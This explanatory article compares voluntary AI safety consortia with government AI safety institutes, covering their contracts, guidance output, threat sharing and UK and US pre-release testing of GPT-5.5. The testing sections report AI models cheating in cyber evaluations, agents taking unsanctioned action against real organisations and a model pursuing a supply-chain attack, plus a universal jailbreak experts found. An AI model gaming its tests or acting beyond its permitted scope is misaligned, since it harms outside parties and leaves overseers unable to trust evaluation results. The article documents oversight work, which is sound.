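# Public-private consortia and government AI safety institutes: how the two compare and what each has achieved

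## What are the two models, and where did they come from?

An AI safety consortium is a voluntary membership body in which companies, universities and civil-society groups pool their work on making AI safer. A government AI safety institute is a state body that studies and tests advanced AI with its own staff. Both exist because a small number of developers, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, train the most capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier models. In most countries, no law requires developers to give outsiders access to a frontier model before release, so both consortia and institutes work largely by agreement.

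The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency in the Department of Commerce, runs both a public-private consortium of more than 280 organisations and a government centre that tests frontier models. Both have changed names since 2023, so "the NIST consortium" and "the US centre" are more stable labels than their official names. The British institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, has also been renamed but is still abbreviated as UK AISI.

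### Four features that separate them

Consortia and institutes differ more in who founds, funds and directs them than in what they can demand of developers.

Only a government can found an AI safety institute. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) traces the model to Britain, where the government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023, renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce that September and then turned it into the AI Safety Institute. An agency, a group of companies or a charity can convene a consortium, provided some members are willing to sign.

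Taxpayers fund government AI safety institutes. In October 2024, Araujo and colleagues put the British institute's budget at £100 million until 2030 and the American institute's at $10 million for 2024/25. Consortium members cover much of the cost of a consortium, through fees or in kind. NIST expects organisations that join its consortium to contribute expertise, models or data, infrastructure for projects, and space for workshops.

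Officials who answer to a minister or cabinet secretary choose what a government institute tests. Control of consortia varies more. NIST warns applicants to its consortium that activities may change with the priorities of the agency and the US government, so members contribute to the work more than they direct it. Companies that set up their own forum direct its work themselves.

A consortium can ask a developer to do only what it agreed to when it joined. Government institutes can also lack the power to compel developers. Araujo and colleagues list a lack of regulatory powers among the defining characteristics of the first institutes, those of Britain, the United States and Japan. The US centre still works this way. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the official page under the centre's current name, lists "voluntary agreements" with developers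 among its tasks. The European Union's AI Office also evaluates models, but it only partly fits the definition because it regulates the EU's AI market as well.

### Evaluation, safeguards and the contracts behind them

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, or of how well its safeguards hold. Safeguards are measures a developer adds to stop a model from helping with harmful requests, such as training it to refuse them or filtering its answers. In *Our First Year*, Ilott and Leung, then UK AISI's director and chief technology officer, describe methods ranging from automated question sets to trials in which novices attempt a potentially harmful task with AI, to measure whether it helps them. They add that the results are not "government safety certificates" and that UK AISI never endorses a model as safe.

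In pre-deployment testing, an outside body evaluates a model before its release, so the developer can still repair a safeguard or postpone the launch. The US centre's 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI provide for both this testing and assessments after release, as CDO Magazine reported in *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

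A safety framework is a developer's own published policy that ties dangerous capabilities to required protections. For example, a company might commit to stricter security once a model can give real help to someone building a biological weapon. A few developers had frameworks before any government asked for them. According to Ilott and Leung, 16 companies at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 promised the British and Korean hosts that they would identify, assess and manage the risks of their models, which made having a framework a public expectation.

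The American bodies also rely on the cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), a contract under which an outside organisation works with a federal laboratory. The laboratory can lend staff and equipment but cannot pay its partner. Every organisation selected for the NIST consortium signs a CRADA unless the law bars it from doing so, in which case NIST may offer another form of agreement. NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, published in July 2026, state that the contract must name each participating individual, and that members may describe the consortium in public only in wording the contract supplies. CRADAs are also used outside consortia. NIST separately announced one between the US centre and OpenMined, a nonprofit.

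### Three kinds of consortium

The NIST consortium is the leading example of a government-convened consortium. NIST, a public agency, screens applicants and sets the programme. The founding members included Amazon, the oil company BP, Cornell University, the Cleveland Clinic and California's technology department, according to statements NIST collected from them.

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Only companies that build frontier models can join, and they fund the Forum. Its members therefore directly control the practices it discusses and have a commercial stake in all of them.

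Partnership on AI is a nonprofit whose members include technology companies, universities, charities and media organisations. Both companies and foundations have given it money. Amazon, DeepMind, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft set it up in 2016, so its origin was as corporate as the Forum's, and the Forum is also legally a nonprofit. Partnership on AI differs from the Forum in its membership, which includes people who do not build AI and may object to how others build it.

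### The American case, with one model inside the other

In the United States the consortium began as part of the institute. NIST (2023) called for consortium members on 2 November 2023, with letters of interest due a month later. In the same announcement, it described plans for the new US AI Safety Institute to evaluate capabilities and risks with other agencies and share methods with allied countries. When Gina Raimondo, then Secretary of Commerce, launched the consortium on 8 February 2024, NIST placed it "under" the institute. Elsewhere, NIST said the consortium's purpose was to support the institute, with more than 200 organisations helping to develop guidelines and standards for measuring AI.

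Under this plan, the consortium would supply breadth and the institute would do the testing. A company could also deal with the same agency both as a consortium member and as a developer whose models were being tested. Microsoft, for example, joined the consortium at its launch and in 2026 signed an agreement to let the US centre test its models.

The consortium is now less clearly part of the centre, at least on paper. When NIST relaunched the consortium in May 2026, it presented the group as its own and did not mention the centre. Both remain within NIST, so comparing the American consortium with the American institute partly means comparing two programmes of one agency.

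### Foundings and renamings

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2016 | Six technology companies found Partnership on AI |
| July 2023 | Four developers found the Frontier Model Forum |
| November 2023 | Britain and the United States announce their AI Safety Institutes |
| February 2024 | NIST launches the AI Safety Institute Consortium (AISIC) |
| 14 February 2025 | The British institute becomes the AI Security Institute |
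| 3 June 2025 | The US institute becomes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) |
| 29 May 2026 | AISIC becomes the NIST AI Consortium |
| Autumn 2026 | CAISI becomes the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) |

The British institute's renaming narrowed its stated remit. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyber-attacks and crime, and would not deal with free speech. He also announced a team on criminal misuse, shared with the Home Office. The focus changed less than the new name suggests, because cyber-attacks and chemical and biological misuse already led the list of evaluations that Ilott and Leung gave for the institute's first year. The item on that list most vulnerable to the change was the institute's work on AI's effects on society.

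The American change of June 2025 went further, because it altered the purpose of the testing. Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, presented the new name as a break with "censorship and regulations". According to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*, the centre kept its evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks and its voluntary agreements with developers. It was also to assess foreign AI systems, including searching them for hidden backdoors, and to resist what the administration regarded as overregulation abroad. When NIST (2026) briefed its advisory committee in March 2026, the first of the centre's five focus areas was the spread of AI through the US economy. Two of the five concerned security, and none used the word "safety".

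The consortium followed in May 2026. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that the change carried out a recommendation in the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan. NIST described the new emphasis as measurement, standards, innovation, investment, security and "economically beneficial adoption", and said that much of the earlier work would continue. One of the six new task groups revives the old group on chemical and biological security. Existing members had to sign an amended CRADA, and NIST expected activities to "resume in earnest" in August 2026, which implies that they had slowed or stopped.

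The renaming of autumn 2026 was a change in vocabulary. President Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that US documents would replace "artificial" with "super", and he signed an order to that effect a week later (Hendrix, 2026, *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*). Friesen's *What is Super Intelligence?* (2024), an explainer that NASA revised after the order, identifies it as Executive Order 14434. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* noted that the new term covers the same technologies as the statutory definition of AI, although officials had 60 days to propose another. Researchers use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical system far beyond human ability, and the US centre's new title does not mean that it tests such systems.

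The centre's mission statement supports this. The CAISI version, preserved on Purdue University's partner page *National Institute of Standards and Technology*, describes the centre as industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing commercial AI systems. NIST now uses the same sentence with "SI" in place of "AI". The exact day of the switch is unclear, but the new name was in the press by 12 October, when CNA published *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. As of 20 October, NIST's page for joining the consortium invited work on "super intelligence" but still had the heading "NIST AI Consortium".

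### Four tests

An organization's name and mission statement are weak evidence of what it achieves. Four tests give better evidence, and each needs a standard that an organization could fail to meet.

The membership criterion concerns who takes part in a body's work. For an institute, this means the developers it has agreements with and the outside experts it consults. A body meets the criterion if every developer of a current frontier model participates on terms that cover its most capable systems, and if people without a commercial stake can change the work as well as attend. A long list of members is not enough, because 280 organisations could join without the most important developer among them.

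Capacity here means the ability to judge a frontier model independently, which takes skilled staff, computing power and enough access to the model. A body meets this standard if its own people can establish, before release, something important that the developer had not already told them. Repeating a developer's tests and confirming the results is useful but meets a lower standard.

Independence matters because an oversight body can be captured, meaning that it comes to serve the interests of those it oversees or those who control it. An institute with no ties to industry could still yield to a minister, and a consortium could depend on its largest paying members even if it is free of ministers. A body gives convincing evidence of its independence when it publishes an unwelcome finding, or delivers it to someone with the power to act, and keeps its money, staff and access afterwards. Formal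 protections, such as a right to publish without the developer's consent, make independence more likely but do not prove it.

Effect on practice is the hardest test to pass because it depends on what developers would have done if the body had not existed. A developer may fix a weak safeguard the same week an institute reports it, but have already planned the fix. Passing therefore requires a specific, dated change to a model, a safeguard, a release or a safety framework, and some reason to think the developer would not have made it anyway. If a developer said it fixed a flaw because an outside tester found it, that would nearly be enough. A signature on a joint statement would fall well short, as would a published guideline that no developer can be shown to follow.

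## How does a consortium work, and what does it produce?

An organisation joins the NIST consortium by sending a short letter, passing a screening and signing a contract. It can then contribute staff time, data or models to the consortium's task groups. NIST wants these groups to produce draft standards, templates and measurement methods. The Frontier Model Forum admits far fewer members and asks more of them, and they keep some of what they exchange confidential.

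### Joining the NIST consortium

Applicants can send the letter of interest through a web form, by email or on paper. NIST asks for an address and a contact person, the role the organisation would play, the expertise it would bring, and any products, services or data it would use. The agency estimates that the letter takes about five minutes to complete. NIST will not treat anything in it as proprietary, so applicants should leave out trade secrets. Only legal entities can apply, so unaffiliated researchers cannot take part. NIST encourages foreign organisations to apply.

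Letters have no deadline, and NIST expects to review them about twice a year. It selects organisations with relevant technical capabilities and complete letters, first come, first served. NIST screens and verifies every applicant under its internal procedures before offering a contract. Membership therefore means that an organisation had relevant capabilities and passed the screening, not that NIST thought it more useful than a later applicant.

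These rules are close to the old ones. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* set out the same open eligibility and type of contract when the consortium had its first name. The email address for applications has changed. In the founding notice of November 2023, NIST told applicants to write to the US AI Safety Institute's email account, but they now write to the consortium's own account.

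The contract is the CRADA described earlier. Each member names a project team and a principal investigator, who leads its part of the research. Someone with authority to bind the organisation legally has to sign. The contract must name every participant, including people who help with the research but never deal with NIST or another member. A new team member cannot start until NIST has returned a fully signed amendment naming them. In the summer of 2026, NIST was also putting off changes to project teams until it had finished amending existing members' contracts. A company that moves its staff around often will find this slow, but the process gives NIST a complete record of who is taking part.

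Each member then works in a task group. NIST does not explain in its FAQs or on its application page how it matches members to groups, although the obvious basis is the role and expertise each member offered in its letter. Members also receive the complete list of the consortium's activities, with goals and outcomes.

### The six task groups

In the Federal Register notice of 29 May 2026, NIST (2026) asked the consortium to build "a new measurement science" for AI. In practice this means agreed ways to measure what AI systems can do, how reliably they do it and what harm they might cause. The same day, NIST announced six groups to carry out the work.

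| Task group | What it is to deliver | Kind of product |
|---|---|---|
| AI Testing, Evaluation, Verification and Validation (TEVV) Zero Draft | Early drafts of standards for checking whether a system meets its design requirements and suits its intended use | Guidance |
| Annotation for AI Risks & Validity | A tool kit for assessing risks and impacts, for use in NIST's programme Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) | Measurement method |
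| AI Evaluation and Measurement Methods | A prioritised account of gaps, barriers and open questions in the science of evaluation | Research agenda |
| Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations (BENGAL) | Ways to deal with misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and susceptibility to attack in large language models | Research |
| AI Documentation Cards | Standard templates for documenting datasets, models, systems and tests | Guidance |
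| Chemical and Biological Security | An exchange of insights on new ways to measure and evaluate AI in this field | Shared information |

BENGAL, a joint effort with the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, is meant to let analysts use language models with confidence. The chemical and biological group's work is closest to the dangers that government institutes test for. None of the six is assigned to test a particular frontier model.

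The "zero draft" is the most unusual of these products. Committees run by private standards organisations normally write standards, and they can take a long time to agree on a first text. For a zero draft, NIST instead gathers views from interested parties, writes as thorough a draft as it can, and submits it to these organisations. Consortium members can thus influence a standard while its terms and structure are still open, though they do not decide whether anyone adopts it.

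This work began before the relaunch. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page includes a comment dated 12 September 2025 on NIST's outline of a draft TEVV standard. That outline is the clearest dated product from 2025 in the consortium's field, but crediting it to the consortium alone would be generous, since NIST also took comments from outside the consortium. The same caution applies to NIST's 2024 draft guidance on managing the misuse of powerful models. The US institute wrote that guidance, though consortium members had an interest in it.

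The notice may also create smaller, restricted groups within the open consortium. An automated summary, PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider* (2026), mentions separate groups for national-security research, whose members NIST would choose at its sole discretion and who would have to meet extra security requirements. If the summary is accurate, NIST could exclude a consortium member from the most sensitive work. The summary also lists healthcare, law enforcement, energy, agriculture and the security of AI data centres among the areas of focus.

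Little is publicly known about the consortium's first two years. FedScoop reported at the relaunch that NIST had not published records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments. The members may have done useful work in private, such as helping NIST staff correct drafts, but outsiders cannot tell which drafts they helped with or how much difference they made.

### What membership does not give

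NIST's published terms don give members access to each other's unreleased models. NIST asks members to contribute models, data or products, but each member chooses what to offer. The US centre tests unreleased models under separate agreements with their developers, and universities in the consortium are not parties to those agreements. The public statement NIST allows members to make includes a disclaimer that the agency does not evaluate commercial products under the consortium.

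Members do not get a vote on federal policy. NIST sets the programme and warns applicants that it cannot guarantee it will use the products they propose. A member can argue for a stricter test in a task group, but under the published terms it cannot force NIST to include one.

NIST tightly restricts what members can say publicly about the consortium's work. Beyond the approved statement, members may share NIST's own announcements on social media, but not other people's posts about the work. A member that plans to publish something longer, such as an opinion article, must send the draft to NIST for clearance with its public affairs staff. On a plain reading of these rules, a civil-society group that loses an argument inside a task group needs NIST's permission to tell the public about it, which removes one of the few ways such a group can apply pressure.

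### The Frontier Model Forum's structure and guidance

The Forum's founders planned for companies to run it with outside advice. According to Google's July 2023 announcement, *Frontier Model Forum*, an executive board and a working group would lead it, and an advisory board with a range of backgrounds would help guide its strategy. Chris Meserole became executive director that October. Meserole (2026) told a congressional subcommittee on 4 June 2026 that the Forum had six member firms, the same number as two years earlier.

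To join the Frontier Model Forum, a company must meet the criteria in the Forum's *Membership*. It must show that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. It must publicly acknowledge that such models pose risks to public safety and society, and publish its guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks. It must have a safety review process that could lead it to delay or suspend a model's release. It must also support safety research, including third-party evaluations, and commit to funding the Forum's safety efforts for at least three years.

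These conditions are more demanding than NIST's, and a developer without a published safety policy would fail them. However, they leave the most important judgement to the company. A member has to show that its review process could stop a release, but it does not have to accept a common threshold for when the process must do so.

Guidance is the Forum's most visible product. By the end of July 2026 it had published 18 issue briefs, which are short papers on single topics, and five longer technical reports. The first brief, in October 2023, explained what red teaming is, meaning deliberate attempts by testers to make a model misbehave. Four technical reports on safety frameworks followed between April and August 2025:

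- *Frontier Capability Assessments* (22 April) covers the procedures for finding out whether a model has dangerous capabilities.
- *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (18 June) deals with how to classify risks and where to set the levels that trigger protections.
- *Frontier Mitigations* (30 June) is about the protections themselves.
- *Third-Party Assessments* (4 August) concerns reviews by outsiders.

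A fifth report, on managing advanced cyber risks, came out on 13 February 2026. The 2026 briefs have moved towards newer problems, such as securing AI agents (3 June) and monitoring a model's "chain of thought", the written reasoning that many models produce before they answer (27 January). Another brief, from 23 February, covers adversarial distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a competitor's model to copy its abilities. Members have both commercial and safety reasons to oppose this, because a copied model takes away their customers and may lack their safeguards.

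### Sharing threats and vulnerabilities

The Forum's other main product is a channel for sharing confidential information. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, dated 28 March 2025, reported that all the Forum's members had signed the agreement. The Forum's staff had spent the previous year working out its scope with the companies' experts and lawyers. Lawyers were needed because competitors that exchange information can violate antitrust law, which forbids collusion, and because each company has trade secrets to protect.

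The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* divides what members may share into three categories. Vulnerabilities are flaws in a model or its safeguards, including jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it, along with information about who is behind them. Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping with biological weapons or cyber-attacks, or acting autonomously.

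If one developer finds a jailbreak that gets its own model to give detailed help with a cyber-attack, the same technique might well work on other companies' models. Under the agreement, the developer can share the technique and examples of it through the Forum's secure channel, and the other members can try it on their own systems before an attacker does. The agreement is voluntary, so the developer could also keep the finding to itself.

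The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of 16 February 2026 reports that members had used the channel to exchange information in all three categories, including collections of jailbreaks, and that this had "supported firms' efforts" to make their models safer. It also reports that the Forum had used the agreement to develop guidance and test datasets for dual-use prompts, which are questions that both a legitimate scientist and an attacker might ask.

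This is the Forum's account of its own work, and it includes no count of disclosures and no example of a flaw that a member fixed as a result. Some secrecy is justified, since attackers could use a working jailbreak if it were published. But the Forum could publish the number of reports shared each year, or how long a fix typically takes after a warning, without revealing how any attack works. Until it does, outsiders can confirm that the channel exists but can't judge how much information members share through it.

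The Forum planned to widen the arrangement through a pilot with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers, and through more channels to governments. In a May 2026 issue brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) described how a developer might informally brief an agency about a new capability or early red-teaming results. It argued that companies need clearer frameworks and legal protections if they are to share more. The request is partly reasonable, because a company that fears a lawsuit will say less, but members are asking for protection while their disclosures would remain voluntary.

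### Grants from the AI Safety Fund

The Forum's AI Safety Fund pays outside researchers. The Forum's four founding companies set it up in late 2023 with several donors, including the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn. The fund began with more than $10 million and made its first awards in April 2024, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. Its initial funding was about as much as the American institute had to spend in 2024/25.

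The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, published on 11 December 2025, describes a second round of grants. Eleven organisations, chosen from over 100 applicants, shared more than $5 million, an average of at least $450,000 each. Apollo Research received money to build monitors that could catch an AI agent scheming, or covertly pursuing aims that its developer did not intend. Morgan State University will compare how people carry out cybersecurity work with and without AI tools. The public announcement came about a year after the fund asked for proposals in late 2024, a long time in a field where several generations of models can appear in a year.

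Some of the money has already led to tests that others can use. The Frontier Model Forum's June 2025 update, *Latest from the FMF*, describes one of them, the Virology Capabilities Test. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, developed it to assess whether a frontier model could help a malicious person do dangerous work with viruses. Outsiders can examine the test, unlike the information that members exchange confidentially.

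The fund's first manager, the independent Meridian Institute, announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Frontier Model Forum took over. The Forum's *AI Safety Fund* says that the remaining money will go to narrowly defined projects on urgent problems, and it does not mention new contributions. It is awkward that an association of developers now manages grants for research that includes independent tests of their models.

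### Partnership on AI, MLCommons and the Coalition for Secure AI

Partnership on AI mainly produces guidance, and its mixed membership leads it to cover a wider range of subjects than the Forum does. *Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media*, from February 2023, covers AI-generated images, audio and video, and some of the organisations that support it have published case studies of how they apply it. In October 2023 the partnership published *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, which recommends different precautions depending on how capable a model is and how its developer releases it. A September 2025 report covers detecting failures in AI agents as they work, before they complete an irreversible action.

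MLCommons makes benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing systems. The consortium was already known for MLPerf, which measures how fast computers train and run AI models, when it released version 1.0 of AILuminate in December 2024. AILuminate sends a chatbot thousands of prompts in 12 categories of hazard, such as violent crime and child sexual exploitation. Other AI models then judge whether each answer breaks the rules for its category, and the system receives one of five grades from "poor" to "excellent". MLCommons keeps some of the prompts secret so that developers cannot train their models to pass. It added a French version in February 2025 and released an early version of a jailbreak benchmark in October 2025. The jailbreak benchmark measures how much worse a system does when someone tries to defeat its safeguards.

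AILuminate covers ordinary chatbot hazards better than the extreme ones that government institutes focus on. A high grade means that a system seldom gave a bad answer to the test prompts, but it does not show whether the underlying model could help an expert design a weapon.

The Coalition for Secure AI began in July 2024 under OASIS Open, a standards organisation, with Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic among its founders. It writes technical guidance for people who protect AI systems from attack. In November 2025 it published two papers, one on how to respond to security incidents that involve AI and one on how to sign model files cryptographically so that users can check that nobody has tampered with them. In January 2026 it published guidance on securing the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect AI models to outside tools and data. Security teams can use this advice without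 waiting for agreement on how dangerous frontier models are.

### Why organisations join

Most members of the NIST consortium give up little by joining, and they gain close contact with the people who write the drafts. In statements NIST collected at the launch, the president of the chipmaker AMD said his company was excited to work with NIST on trustworthy AI. Susan Gonzales, head of AIandYou, praised the agency's "commitment to inclusion" and the many perspectives in the group. Such remarks are partly courtesy, but they fit two plausible motives. Suppliers may join to learn early what their customers may one day have to measure, and civil-society groups to be present when others choose those measurements. Prestige is a weaker motive than it looks, because NIST lets members say little about their membership.

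Frontier developers have more specific reasons to join. A company in the Frontier Model Forum may hear about an attack on a competitor's model in time to protect its own. It can also address government jointly with five other large companies. The Forum joined the NIST consortium as a founding member in February 2024, and between September 2024 and March 2026 it sent the US government five public comments, four of them to NIST or its testing centre. When Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, the Forum said its members wanted to get safety right because it was the right thing to do and because safer AI would be more useful to society. A company can hold both reasons and also hope that good voluntary practice will make strict regulation seem unnecessary.

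### Why consensus guidance tends to be mild

A voluntary body depends on members who can leave. Suppose its members draft a recommendation that developers delay a release if it fails a certain test. A company that expects to fail has good reason to object, and the other members must then weaken the recommendation or risk losing the company. Losing a small member matters little, but losing a leading developer means losing its money, its data and much of the body's claim to represent the industry, so they will usually weaken the recommendation. Even if everyone acts in good faith, the final text can end up containing only what every large member already does or is willing to do.

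The Forum's output fits this account. It describes *Frontier Capability Assessments* as a "snapshot of current practices", so the report starts from what companies do. Eight of its 18 issue briefs have "preliminary", "emerging" or "early" in the title. These words may simply reflect the uncertainty of a young science, and a body that claimed certainty about biological risk thresholds in 2025 would have deserved less trust. They also make it easier for a member to support a document without promising to follow it.

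AILuminate shows that consensus does not always have this effect. Companies that would never sign a document criticising their own products can agree on a testing method and then have to accept the grades. They bargain hard over which hazards to include and what counts as a bad answer before anyone knows for certain who will do badly. This suggests that a consortium can be stricter when it designs a measurement than when it recommends conduct.

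Defenders of consortia reply that shared terms and methods must come first. Two developers cannot compare their results if they mean different things by "red teaming", and a government cannot sensibly require a test that nobody knows how to run. The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* presents the first version of a severity scale and invites comments until 21 December 2026. It says that without a common method, organisations may rate the same jailbreak differently and work on minor flaws before serious ones.

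The Forum's publications give this defence some support because they have become more specific over time, roughly as the defenders would predict. The Forum began by defining red teaming in 2023, moved to the components of safety frameworks in November 2024 and to thresholds in 2025, and by 2026 was writing about particular kinds of attack. However, more specific guidance can still leave every decision to the developer.

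The defence is harder to accept for the NIST consortium, which began work in January 2024 and has had time to settle at least some basic terms. Yet in May 2026 NIST asked one of the six new groups to identify gaps and open questions in the science of evaluation, a task one would expect a consortium to start with. The change of administration and the long pause in the consortium's activities explain part of the delay. But 280 organisations could not keep the work moving while the agency decided what it wanted from them, which is a weakness of depending on a government convener.

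## How does a government institute test a model, and what can it demand?

No British statute or US federal law requires a developer to hand over an unreleased model, so each government test depends on an agreement the developer could have declined. The institute chooses the tasks, runs the model on them and reports to the developer, which then decides whether to change anything before launch. For example, UK AISI and the US centre both tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its launch in April 2026, and OpenAI published a summary of their findings.

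### The access agreements

UK AISI has no statutory basis. It calls its security work with Anthropic and OpenAI "voluntary collaborations" in its list of publications. In December 2025 it extended its work with Google DeepMind through a research memorandum of understanding. Such a memorandum records what two parties intend to do and usually creates no duty that a court would enforce. In May 2026 UK AISI announced a partnership with Microsoft covering high-risk capabilities, safeguards and societal resilience.

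These arrangements have still let UK AISI study more than 30 frontier systems in two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. But a minister can rename or redirect the institute without asking Parliament, as Peter Kyle did in February 2025.

The US centre signed its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in 2024. By the end of that year, it and UK AISI had jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. In May 2026 the centre, then called CAISI, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It said it had renegotiated the earlier agreements to reflect the Commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. It also said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased. That total seems to include tests done after release, so it does not show how often the centre tested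 a model before release.

Under these agreements, evaluators from other agencies can take part, and tests can run in classified environments. Classified testing is useful for assessing a model's weapons and cyber-attack capabilities, because the best questions may draw on secrets that the government would not give a company. CAISI's announcement contains no minimum testing period, no rule on which models a developer must submit and no penalty for holding one back. It describes the changes developers make after testing as "voluntary product improvements".

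### What the developer hands over

According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, which reports the model's safety testing, UK AISI and the US centre each received two checkpoints, or saved versions of the model. One was representative of the version OpenAI planned to launch, and the other refused fewer cyber requests.

Testers need the less restricted version to measure capability. If a model refuses to attack a test network, they learn that the safeguard worked that time, but not whether the model could have carried out the attack. Someone who later bypassed the refusals or stole the model would have its full ability. Testers also need the launch version, to try to break the safeguards that users will encounter. In the US centre's cyber work, experts used the launch version and switched to the less restricted one when they met a refusal.

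CAISI reported that developers "frequently" supply models with reduced or removed safeguards. Some tests may not include such a version, and those tests may understate what a model can do.

### The tasks and the runs

UK AISI tested GPT-5.5 on narrow cyber tasks and on cyber ranges. The narrow tasks come in several levels of difficulty, up to expert. The ranges are simulated networks in which a model has to link many steps, as a real intruder would. One range simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, which UK AISI estimates would take an expert 20 hours.

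| UK AISI test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Expert tasks solved at least once in five attempts | 90.5% ± 12.9 | 71.4% ± 19.8 |
| Expert tasks, success rate on a single attempt | 66.7% ± 15.9 | 52.4% ± 19.2 |
| 32-step corporate network completed | 1 of 10 attempts | Not completed |

The percentages and margins in the first row fit a set of 21 expert tasks, of which GPT-5.5 solved 19 and GPT-5.4 solved 15. With so few tasks, a gap of four is suggestive but not conclusive. UK AISI judged GPT-5.5 the strongest model it had tested on narrow tasks, though its lead was within the margin of error. The two rows together suggest that the tasks GPT-5.5 missed were much harder for it than the rest, and that it wasn't just unlucky. If it had a 66.7% chance of solving each task, five independent attempts would solve 1 − (1/3)⁵, or about 99.6%, of them.

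One success in ten on the range is also an imprecise result. A standard 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from under 1% to about 45%. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* later reported that GPT-5.5 scored three in ten on the same range, a difference that chance could explain. Even a true rate of 10% would not be reassuring, because an attacker who could make ten independent attempts would have about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once.

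Results also depend on how much computing the testers allow. UK AISI let GPT-5.5 use up to 50 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) on each attempt at a narrow task, and up to 100 million on a range. Performance was still improving at those limits, so someone who let the model use more tokens might get more out of it.

OpenAI used a more generous scoring rule for its own cyber ranges. It ran each of 15 scenarios 16 times and counted a scenario as passed if the model succeeded at least once. GPT-5.5 passed 14. Under that rule, GPT-5.5's single success on UK AISI's range would also have counted as a pass. The rule suits a company that wants to know whether a capability exists at all, but the institute's figure better shows how reliably the model succeeds.

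UK AISI judged from the range result that GPT-5.5 might be able to attack a small, poorly defended company network on its own, from start to finish, if it already had access. But the ranges leave out many features of real networks, including defensive tools, and the model failed on a separate range that simulates an industrial control system.

The US centre's tests supported the same conclusion, though OpenAI published no figures from them. GPT-5.5 beat earlier GPT models on a set of hacking challenges and a test of finding software flaws, but when the centre's experts probed the model themselves, they saw only a marginal gain over GPT-5.3-Codex.

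### When a test goes wrong

A high score can mislead if the model reached the answer in a way the testers did not intend. UK AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Staff therefore have to read the record of what the model did as well as count its successes.

Models can also act outside the test. Later in 2026, UK AISI disclosed that AI agents in a routine cyber evaluation had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. In October it published an analysis of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, which reaches its target through software the target relies on. It also described security changes to its evaluations and the work that remained.

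In the US, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) have since given developers guidance on the same problem. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes the ten practices for training and evaluation that they published on 16 October 2026. These include strict limits on network access and ways to stop an agent quickly. The US centre developed the document with the NSA and CISA, and ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that a task group of the NIST consortium commented on it. The practices include notifying the government of incidents, but all ten are voluntary.

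### Breaking the safeguards

UK AISI also tested whether GPT-5.5's safeguards would stop a determined attacker. After six hours, its experts found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across many requests. The jailbreak got prohibited answers to every malicious cyber query that OpenAI supplied for the test, including in long exchanges where the model used tools.

Six hours of expert time is a useful, if rough, measure of the effort an attack would take. But OpenAI supplied the queries, so the result doesn't show how well the safeguards would handle requests the company had not thought of.

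OpenAI then made several updates to its safeguards and gave UK AISI a version to check, but a configuration issue in that version prevented the institute from verifying whether the final safeguards worked. OpenAI disclosed this in the system card and said it "remains committed to working with UK AISI on safeguards".

### From confidential report to publication

The institute reports its findings to the developer in confidence before anything appears in public. The developer can then act on a weakness before attackers learn of it, but it also writes its own account of the findings.

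OpenAI summarised both institutes' work on GPT-5.5 in its system card, and UK AISI published a separate evaluation. The institute's listing describes GPT-5.5 as "one of the strongest models we have tested on our cyber tasks" and the second model to complete one of its multi-step simulations, which agrees with the main points of OpenAI's account. UK AISI also compares results across developers. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview substantially exceeded the institute's earlier estimates of how quickly models were improving.

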